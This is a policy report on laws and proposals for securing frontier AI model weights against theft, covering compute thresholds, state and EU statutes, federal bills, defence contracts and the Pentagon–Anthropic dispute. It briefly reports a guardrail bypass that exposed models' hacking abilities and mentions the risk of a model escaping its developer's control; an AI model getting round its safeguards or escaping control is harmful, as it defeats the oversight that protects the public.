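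SAFE-AI's lower tiers cover models far below the frontier. Tier 2 starts at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counted 11 models above that threshold in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Because Tier 2 covers a thousandfold range of compute, the developer of a model like GPT-3 would need the same kind of plan and yearly audit as the developer of a model just below the frontier. According to an older copy of Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, almost half the models above 10^23 FLOP had weights that anyone could download. Guarding copies of a public model against theft is pointless, as RAND noted in 2024, but sabotage before release could still do harm.

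Tier 3 has no lower limit. Mitch and colleagues say the regime would cover developers above a risk threshold, but their tiers would require a university group with a small general-purpose model to register it and meet the baseline standards. If the baseline really matched SL3, the group would need an insider threat programme and an elite outside team to stage attacks. It would then certify its own compliance, a method that has already failed with better-funded organisations. Removing Tier 3 would avoid much paperwork and probably make little difference to security.

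Tier 1 would grow as well. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first model above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The number of developers would grow more slowly because large firms release several models each, but a fixed threshold would eventually cover firms well behind the leaders.

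SAFE-AI's board could raise the threshold or tie it to the largest current model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest will stay at about 15 a year, although its estimates are very uncertain. A moving threshold would keep the regulator focused on frontier models. But a model can remain dangerous after a bigger one is trained, so the board would need a reason to believe that the models it released from Tier 1 were no longer dangerous if stolen.

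Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier. A spending threshold suits a security law in one respect, because a thief who breaks into a company may take its research as well as a finished model. But it would miss a small firm that found a much cheaper way to build a powerful model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also describes generic thresholds based on a developer's characteristics as undesirable at present.

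*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about compute thresholds. Some support them, some reject them, and others would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. The strongest argument for compute is practical. According to the California report, a developer can estimate it before building the model, and outsiders such as data centre operators may be able to check the figure. The report concludes that compute works best as an easy first filter for finding firms that deserve a closer look. SAFE-AI could work like the chemical programme, using compute to decide who must register and tests of a model's abilities to decide how well the developer must protect it.

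### Standards and inspectors still to come

None of the three regimes could fully operate right away. SAFE-AI and SecureAI depend on AI security standards that Mitch and colleagues expected NIST to develop, and FASSO would have to write its own AI-specific rules. SecureAI could use RAND's security levels instead, despite the disputes over SL4 and SL5.

Auditors also need agreed methods. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. The participants ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh among the field's most important needs, and specifications for the most demanding staged attacks second among its most cost-effective projects. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and could profit from the recommendations, as they disclose. But the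 need for agreed methods is real, because all three regimes rely on audits.

SAFE-AI would also need staff for its regulator. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, reports wide agreement across the political spectrum that CAISI has too few people and too little money. Under one proposal, CAISI would test models before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. SAFE-AI's drafters would similarly have to decide whether a developer could keep training while waiting for the regulator to approve its security plan.

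With 100 inspectors, the institute could assign ten to each of the ten Tier 1 developers, but yearly audits of dozens of Tier 2 developers would soon draw many of them away. SecureAI and FASSO would leave most inspection to third-party assessors, but those firms would have to find people with the same scarce skills. FASSO could at least start work without waiting for Congress or OMB.

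## Statutes for frontier AI developers, in force and proposed

California and the European Union already have laws on security at frontier AI developers, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. California and New York require a developer to publish a security plan and follow it, but do not specify how strong the protection must be. The European law requires an "adequate" level of protection. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026, although its members and several companies had made proposals.

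### What the enacted laws require

| Law | Who it covers | Security duty | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and earn more than $500 million a year | Publish and follow a plan that covers unreleased weights | No audit required |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Largely the same developers | Publish and follow a similar plan | A new state office |
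| Illinois's SB 315 (January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Adopt safeguards for weights | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those above 10^25 FLOP | "Adequate" protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer's plan, or "frontier AI framework", to describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The clause does not mention training methods or data, so a framework can leave them out. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but also created an office in the state's Department of Financial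 Services to oversee developers.

Illinois appears to go further by requiring large developers to protect model weights as well as describe how they protect them. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, the state requires these developers to adopt safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The requirement does not specify how capable an attacker the safeguards must stop.

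The EU AI Act applies to American developers that offer their models in Europe. They can show that they meet its "adequate" standard by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the developer expects. They must then adopt a list of protections for their model weights, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. An earlier draft set a minimum of SL3 on RAND's scale. The final code dropped the reference to RAND but kept much the same attackers, so it comes closer than the American laws to requiring a stated level of security.

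### Publishing a plan and reaching a level

Larkspur, the invented developer from the previous section, could publish a framework that promises multifactor authentication and access logs, both SL1 measures. If it kept that promise, it would probably satisfy SB 53's clause on model weights, even though a professional hacker might still get in. The law also requires the framework to explain how the developer uses recognised standards and best practice, so publishing such a thin plan would be embarrassing, and that embarrassment may be the main deterrent.

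A rival that promised SL4 and missed one control would break the law despite having much better security than Larkspur. This gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises vague or modest. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Publishing security policies still has some value. Before SB 53, a developer could ignore its own policy without breaking any law aimed at AI. Now the state can sue a developer that breaks its published promises, and customers and journalists can compare companies' promises. But this doesn't help much if every developer promises too little, which is likely when most of the loss from a theft falls on other people.

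California may add the missing standard. In November 2026 the state released recommendations for legislation on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The legislature would have to turn them into law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

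### When a developer must report a theft

The laws also differ on whether a developer must report the theft of its weights. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied Larkspur's newest model and used it quietly, the company would probably not have to report the theft under that provision, even if it knew about it. The state would learn of the theft only after someone had been hurt and an investigator had traced the harm to the stolen model.

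The European code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights, even if no one has been injured. A report made before an injury is much more useful to a government trying to limit the damage. California could get the same benefit by removing the injury condition from SB 53.

### Penalties and enforcement

SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. Larkspur, with revenue of $20 billion a year, takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkspur, 3 per cent would be $600 million.

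In the invented theft at the start of this report, a $100 million security programme left the developer with a net loss of $50 million. A $1 million fine, even if it were certain, would barely affect the developer's decision whether to fund the programme. A $600 million fine would offset the loss if the developer thought it had about a one in twelve chance of paying it. The European maximum is therefore large enough to matter even if enforcement is fairly rare, provided the Commission is willing to impose a fine close to it for weak security.

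These laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Developers' duties under the New York and Illinois laws have not begun.

The federal government has also used an older power, export control, against one developer. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them, even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Someone had reportedly found a way around the models' safety guardrails that could expose their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let about 100 trusted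 companies and federal agencies use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

That penalty was far heavier than any fine in the state laws, and the government imposed it without a published standard, an audit or a hearing. It also concerned misuse by people with access to the models, not theft. The episode shows that the government can already act very quickly against a developer, but gives other developers little idea of how to avoid the same treatment.

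### Who may audit a developer

The Illinois audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, will check compliance. If Larkspur has done everything in a weak plan, an auditor may have to give it a good report. Checking whether the plan itself is good enough takes more expertise, and somebody first has to decide who is qualified to do it.

Two California bills from 2025 deal with that problem. As introduced, SB 813 let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would gain a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Similar legal protection might strengthen an industry-led scheme like FASSO, but under SB 813 the state would choose the certifiers and could remove them. The danger is that a lenient certifier would attract more customers and also shield them from lawsuits by the people they harmed.

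In its 2025 form, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits mandated by state law, gave the public a way to report auditors' misconduct, and set rules on their independence. It did not require any developer to undergo an audit, so its effect on frontier security depends on another law creating that duty. A register would still make it harder for a discredited auditor to find new clients who did not know its history.

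Brundage (2026) argues that audits are needed because outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety and security claims. His employer, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer. One of its directors told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. The institute exists to promote audits, but the experience of defence suppliers and health providers supports its main point about self-assessment.

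### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It grew out of their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft also covered matters such as the workforce and free speech. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would also have required the Government Accountability Office to audit the measures protecting model weights.

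The bill would put an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Report incidents, publish information about each new model |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Publish and follow a framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit |
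| Very large | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company counts as a large developer only if it meets both financial tests. A start-up that had raised $5 billion, spent most of it on training and earned almost nothing would therefore need no framework or audit, however dangerous its model. SAFE-AI's cap on fines has the same weakness. Dropping the revenue test would fix the problem in this bill, but the Under Secretary could not do that by regulation because the bill allows the office only to raise the thresholds. For the same reason, the office could not lower the compute threshold, even if better methods made it possible to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power.

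The framework must cover "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", which is close to California's wording. Unlike California's law, the bill would require the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The yearly review would keep the requirements from going out of date like the chemical programme's cyber guidance, which nobody revised for eleven years. It is less clear whether "minimum requirements" could include a level such as SL3. The Under Secretary might claim that power, and a developer might argue in court that the law only allows rules about what a framework must discuss. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that lets the regulations set minimum levels of protection against specified attackers.

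The FRONTIER Act also distinguishes two kinds of audit. Each year, an auditor would report whether a large developer had followed its own framework. At least every six months, a verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. The verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a bad report before the government saw it.

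The bill defines "adequate" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will, in one of several ways, such as by helping someone build a weapon, contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Because the definition covers the "storage" of a model as well as its use, a verifier could consider what a thief might do with poorly guarded weights. But weighing benefits such as new medicines against the chance of theft is an odd way to decide how much security a server needs, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

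The bill handles verifiers' incentives better. Like a shop or a defence supplier, the developer would choose its own checker. However, the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier showed that it had found the fault and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer then failed to make. Verifiers would therefore have reason to look hard for faults and put them in writing. The companies that scanned the researchers' deliberately flawed online shop faced much weaker pressure to do so.

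Auditors and verifiers would be targets for bribery and hacking because they would see a developer's most sensitive records. The bill lets developers impose security rules on them. For the compliance audit, these rules can require auditors to read documents only on company premises and forbid them to take notes. A developer could use such rules to obstruct an auditor. The verifier, at least, would have to record any material limit on its access.

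The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, even if no one had been killed or injured. Breaking the transparency and reporting rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. Suppose Larkspur's framework promised strong protection against stolen passwords, but the company left the fault from the previous section open for 60 days. It could owe up to $60 million, compared with $160 million under SAFE-AI. If it repaired the fault within 30 days, it could still owe up to $30 million, but nothing under SAFE-AI. The FRONTIER Act is therefore weaker than SAFE-AI against a developer that refuses to fix a fault, but stronger against one that waits for an inspector to find it. Even so, $1 million a day is less than 2 per cent of Larkspur's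 daily revenue.

The bill would charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them. Congress would have to fund the Under Secretary's other work, on standards and verifiers, each year, as it did with the chemical inspectors.

### Other federal proposals

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September 2026. As Mills describes it, the bill would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release for their potential use in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This addresses misuse but would do little about theft, because a model is worth stealing as soon as it finishes training, which may be months before release. The bill would be considerably more useful if it also had the agency test developers' networks, since the agency knows more than almost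 anyone about how states steal secrets.

Anthropic has offered members of Congress a draft bill. The plan behind it would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Because developers need to meet only one of these financial thresholds, the plan would cover well-funded start-ups that the FRONTIER Act's main duties would miss. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly and report certain kinds of imminent risk within 72 hours.

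Under the bill described in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could stop a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The bill does not explicitly list poor protection of the model's weights. A regulator who found Larkspur's network unprotected might struggle to prove that a specific disaster was imminent.

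Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he proposed compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent evaluators with "employee-like access". These checks would cover models that have not yet been released. Representative Greg Casar replied that the country should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so.

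OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, citing concerns about cyberattacks, biological misuse and early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the blueprint came out in the same week as the Great American AI Act draft, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was meeting congressional leaders.

In the Senate, the Republican leaders John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care" during September. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. A duty to take reasonable steps can become stricter as defences improve, without new legislation. But developers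 can't be sure what is reasonable until regulators or courts explain it, and very few court cases can guide them on protecting weights from state attackers.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document with no named author, proposes matching the strength of a model's security to the danger it poses. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would create a scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be based on the way the government already classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading developers, as they do at large banks, with full access to test whether the safeguards protect each model from theft and misuse.

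Of the federal proposals, this one most clearly requires developers to reach a set security level. It also would not rely on training compute to measure danger. The timetable looks optimistic, since the agencies would have six months to publish the scale and RAND's experts could not agree on what SL4 and SL5 require. A first version could sensibly cover SL3 and leave the higher levels for later. Examiners would have to pass strict vetting because each would be another insider who could leak a model.

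### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject it regulates, but a president cannot do this by order alone. In December 2025 Trump instead set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from states whose rules conflicted with his policy, according to Mills.

Supporters of federal preemption argue that companies cannot sensibly obey dozens of different laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces a state patchwork that is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 bills related to AI.

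That number is a poor measure of the burden of frontier security rules. Tam describes frontier AI laws in just four states, and Connecticut's deals only with internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The other three share many requirements. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has written an example framework that draws on both the European code and SB 53. METR warns that the framework may not fully comply with either, but the example suggests that one document could meet most of several governments' requirements.

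Security rules are also easier to combine than many other rules. A developer keeps the same model weights for Illinois and New York, so it can usually satisfy both states by meeting the stricter rule everywhere. The argument against a patchwork of state laws becomes stronger if states start to send separate inspectors, demand incompatible reports or require approval before training. A developer facing ten inspections a year could fairly complain, and each team of inspectors would add more people with access to its secrets.

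Supporters of states' power to regulate AI want Congress to set a minimum that states may exceed. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and organisations including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen ask Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The effect on security depends on what the federal law contains. A statute that required SL3 and paid for inspectors would be a good exchange for SB 53's published plans, but one that required only a published plan and cancelled the Illinois safeguards and audits would leave the country less protected than before.

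The companies' position has changed with the terms on offer. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", but its October draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The two positions are consistent only if the draft itself qualifies as a strong federal law. According to Reuters, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Senate negotiators were also considering blocking state enforcement.

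The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general choose to receive developers' incident reports and sue over violations of the federal reporting rules. This would keep some enforcement going if federal officials lost interest or their budget, as happened with the chemical plants. The Act would not let states demand stronger security than the federal rules require.

### Cost, capture and China

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds largely meet the objection about small firms, because a developer would need an audit only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If an annual audit cost $5 million, three years of audits would come to at most 1.5 per cent of that spending. Reaching SL4 would cost far more, but the bill does not clearly require it. Delay is the more serious burden, particularly under rules like those in the American AI Security Act, which might make a release wait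 for a government agency to finish its work.

Critics of the industry worry about capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. In its letter, ARI insists that the government should set the standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". One clause in Anthropic's draft would plainly benefit the company. Under it, no agency except the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and the department would need a judge's approval. That year, the Pentagon had banned Anthropic and Commerce had been giving it orders. Requiring a judge's approval would also protect the public from an official who halted a model for political reasons. Congress used the electricity industry's own text for the 2005 law but gave a federal agency the power to approve and enforce the standards. Any bill that a developer has helped to write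 should have the same safeguard.

Trump's main objection, according to AP, is that rules could hinder an industry he considers critical to global competition. Thune, his party's leader in the Senate, thinks Congress can guard against the worst threats without harming the country's ability to stay ahead. On protecting model weights, Thune has the better argument. If China can copy an American model soon after training, the United States pays for the research and shares the result with its rival. A month spent on security could then preserve more of the American lead than a month of faster research. Trump's objection is stronger against rules that delay releases without making theft harder, and against requirements that no developer yet knows how to meet.

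This may be why weight security has better political prospects than most AI regulation. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 40 in the House. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

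Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act. Wiblin, who favours stronger regulation, suggests that the new Congress begin with measures that already have support in both parties, such as requiring developers to stop China from stealing weights before they train more powerful models. He thinks some such measures could win 70 or more votes in the Senate, enough to override a veto in that chamber. Congress could also attach them to a spending or defence bill that the president needs to sign. The weight-security requirement would be hard to draft, because stopping China means reaching SL4 or SL5, and a law that forbade further training until developers did so could halt the American industry for years.

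## Federal contracts as a lever on AI developers

Congress has passed one law on securing model weights, section 1513 of the yearly defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. It works through contracts and covers only AI that the Defense Department acquires. The General Services Administration (GSA) has proposed its own contract clause for AI, and FedRAMP approves the cloud services through which agencies use several frontier models. None of these clearly requires every developer whose model the government uses to secure the network where it trains its models. Federal agencies also provide so little of a large developer's revenue that the threat of losing their business may not persuade it to do so.

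### What section 1513 asks for

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI. The Secretary must then amend the department's contract rules, or take similar action, so that suppliers have to follow the framework. It must cover insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering, theft and incident reporting, among other things.

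The law covers any AI system the department acquires and everything involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, weights, training data, details of the algorithms and the software used for testing. Unlike CMMC and FedRAMP, which protect the government's information, section 1513 protects the model itself. The protection has to match the national security or foreign policy risk if someone stole the model or tampered with it. This avoids the weakness of SecureAI, RAND's contract regime, whose tiers depend on how agencies use a model.

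For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", which are the computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified information. The law doesn't specify a RAND security level, but the closest is probably SL4 or SL5.

The department also has wide discretion to set weaker requirements. It must weigh their security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development, and it must tailor them narrowly to what each supplier does. Some tailoring is sensible, because a cloud company that only stores a finished model should not have the same duties as the firm that trained it. But an official who wanted to avoid a dispute with suppliers could use either provision to justify weak rules.

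The law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, and it is unclear whether the department has issued either. The law requires only that the department update the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. Ferraro, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, described the provision as "CMMC for AI", and the law does require the framework to build on existing ones, including CMMC, as far as feasible. Four weeks after the update was due, the department suspended the expansion of CMMC's outside audits. If it builds the AI framework on CMMC as it now stands, most developers could end up assessing themselves.

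A neighbouring provision, summarised in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, covers the department's own AI security policy and required a report by 31 August 2026. It does not set contract terms for developers. Congress could add a deadline to section 1513 in the next defence policy act, but that bill has stalled. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, the Senate has not voted on its own, and an analyst quoted in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* expects the final act to be delayed until early 2027.

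### The GSA clause

Agencies buy much of their commercial technology through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts with terms already agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* calls the Schedule the government's largest commercial marketplace. A clause that GSA added to these contracts could therefore apply to many agencies' purchases at once.

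On 6 March 2026, GSA proposed a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have gone into every schedule contract for AI capabilities. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would have overridden sellers' commercial licence terms and set requirements on the origin of AI, on ownership and on how suppliers made changes. It would also have given the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose".

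GSA dropped that licence when it revised the clause on 17 June. The new version also protects suppliers' trade secrets and gives them written notice and a chance to fix a problem before GSA terminates a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause covers data in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude. In *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), Venable still expects substantial obligations for contractors that process government data with these models. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

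| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it protects | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Firms with a Defense Department agreement to develop, deploy, store or host AI | AI that the department acquires, including weights and training data | Law since December 2025, but unclear whether a framework or clause exists |
| GSA clause | Prime contractors, which sign directly with the government, when they provide or use large language models | Government data | Proposed, with a revised text in June 2026 |
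| FedRAMP | Providers of cloud services to agencies | The cloud service and the agency's data in it | In force |

The GSA clause would do little to prevent the theft of a model, because it is meant to protect government data. Someone who copied the weights from a research server might take none of that data.

### The network that no federal assessor sees

An agency can use a model without having a contract with its developer. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, finishes training a model and sends a copy of the weights to a cloud company with FedRAMP approval. The agency pays the cloud company, which runs the model on approved servers that a third-party assessor tests. But Larkspur still has the original weights on its research network, along with earlier versions and the beginnings of its next model, and no FedRAMP assessor tests that network. A spy who broke into it could copy the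 same weights without touching a federal system.

Mitch and colleagues designed SecureAI to assess the developer as well. Section 1513 could do the same when the Defense Department buys directly from Larkspur, because the law covers everything involved in developing the model. If the department buys through the cloud company, though, Larkspur has no defence contract, only an agreement with the cloud company, so it may not count as a "covered entity". GSA's first draft had a similar limit, since it defined the contractor as the firm that signed directly with GSA.

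To close the gap, a clause would have to make the developer's security a condition of selling the model, whoever sells it. It could read: "The contractor may supply a model only if its developer has agreed with the government to protect every copy of the weights, and every system from which someone could copy them, against the attacker described below." The developer should make that agreement directly with the government, because a cloud company may be reluctant to police a firm whose models its customers want.

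The clause would also need to describe the attacker the developer must defend against, as the nuclear rules do, and give government testers or an independent assessor the right to try to break into the developer's network. The developer would have to report a theft even if the thief took no government data. Without these additions, Larkspur could sign the clause and certify its own security without changing anything.

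Larkspur's next model might remain outside the contract, because Section 1513 covers AI that the department has acquired, and the department has not acquired a model that is still in training. If the next model sits on the same network as the acquired one, protecting one will help protect the other. But Larkspur could put its newest work on a separate network that the clause does not cover, which is one reason a contract is a poor substitute for a statute that binds the whole company.

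### What the government's business is worth

A developer can refuse a clause like this by giving up the sales. In 2025 the Defense Department reportedly gave several developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that ceiling for Anthropic's contract. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which cites Bloomberg.

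At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $67 billion a year. Even if the department spent the full $200 million in a single year, that would be 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The company says that all its government contracts together provide less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

Profit is a better guide than sales to what a developer would do to keep federal work. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was reportedly 11 per cent. At that margin, $200 million in sales would produce $22 million in profit. That would easily cover a FedRAMP authorization costing several million dollars, but it is less than half of the $50 million that the developer in the hypothetical theft stood to lose by paying for better security. A developer that sold its model to agencies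 at a token price to win users would have almost no direct profit to lose.

The contract may still be worth more than this calculation suggests, because other customers might read a federal exclusion as a warning. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its conflict with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protections in their contracts. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning shows that Anthropic considers the damage possible, but not how large it would be.

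Private buyers could also copy federal terms. A bank that did not know how to judge a developer's security might ask for whatever approval the Defense Department required. This would multiply the effect of a federal clause, though probably not its effect on the security of model weights, since the bank mainly wants to protect its customers' records.

The government can also offer things developers can't buy elsewhere, such as intelligence about which foreign groups are trying to break into their networks. This would be valuable to a firm trying to reach SL4. But it works as leverage only if the government withholds it from firms that refuse the contract. That would be perverse, because those firms' models would then be easier for foreign intelligence services to steal.

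The government's greatest commercial power over an AI developer is probably its ability to bar its other suppliers from using the developer's model in their federal work. The developer would then lose far more than its own contract. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026, in a dispute about how the military could use Claude.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had worked with the military since June 2024 and says it was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused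 on the second day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label previously used mainly for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The same day, GSA published its first draft clause, which included the licence for "any lawful Government purpose".

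Hegseth implied that the designation would require companies working for the military to stop doing business with Anthropic altogether. Anthropic argued that the law allowed him to restrict only the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts. A great deal of money depended on which interpretation was right, because many large companies do some work for the military and much more for other customers.

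### What exclusion cost each side

Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that cites Al Jazeera and Reuters. Even $2 billion would be ten times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon contract and about 3 per cent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic is suing over the exclusion, so it has reason to estimate its losses generously, and no court has confirmed the amount.

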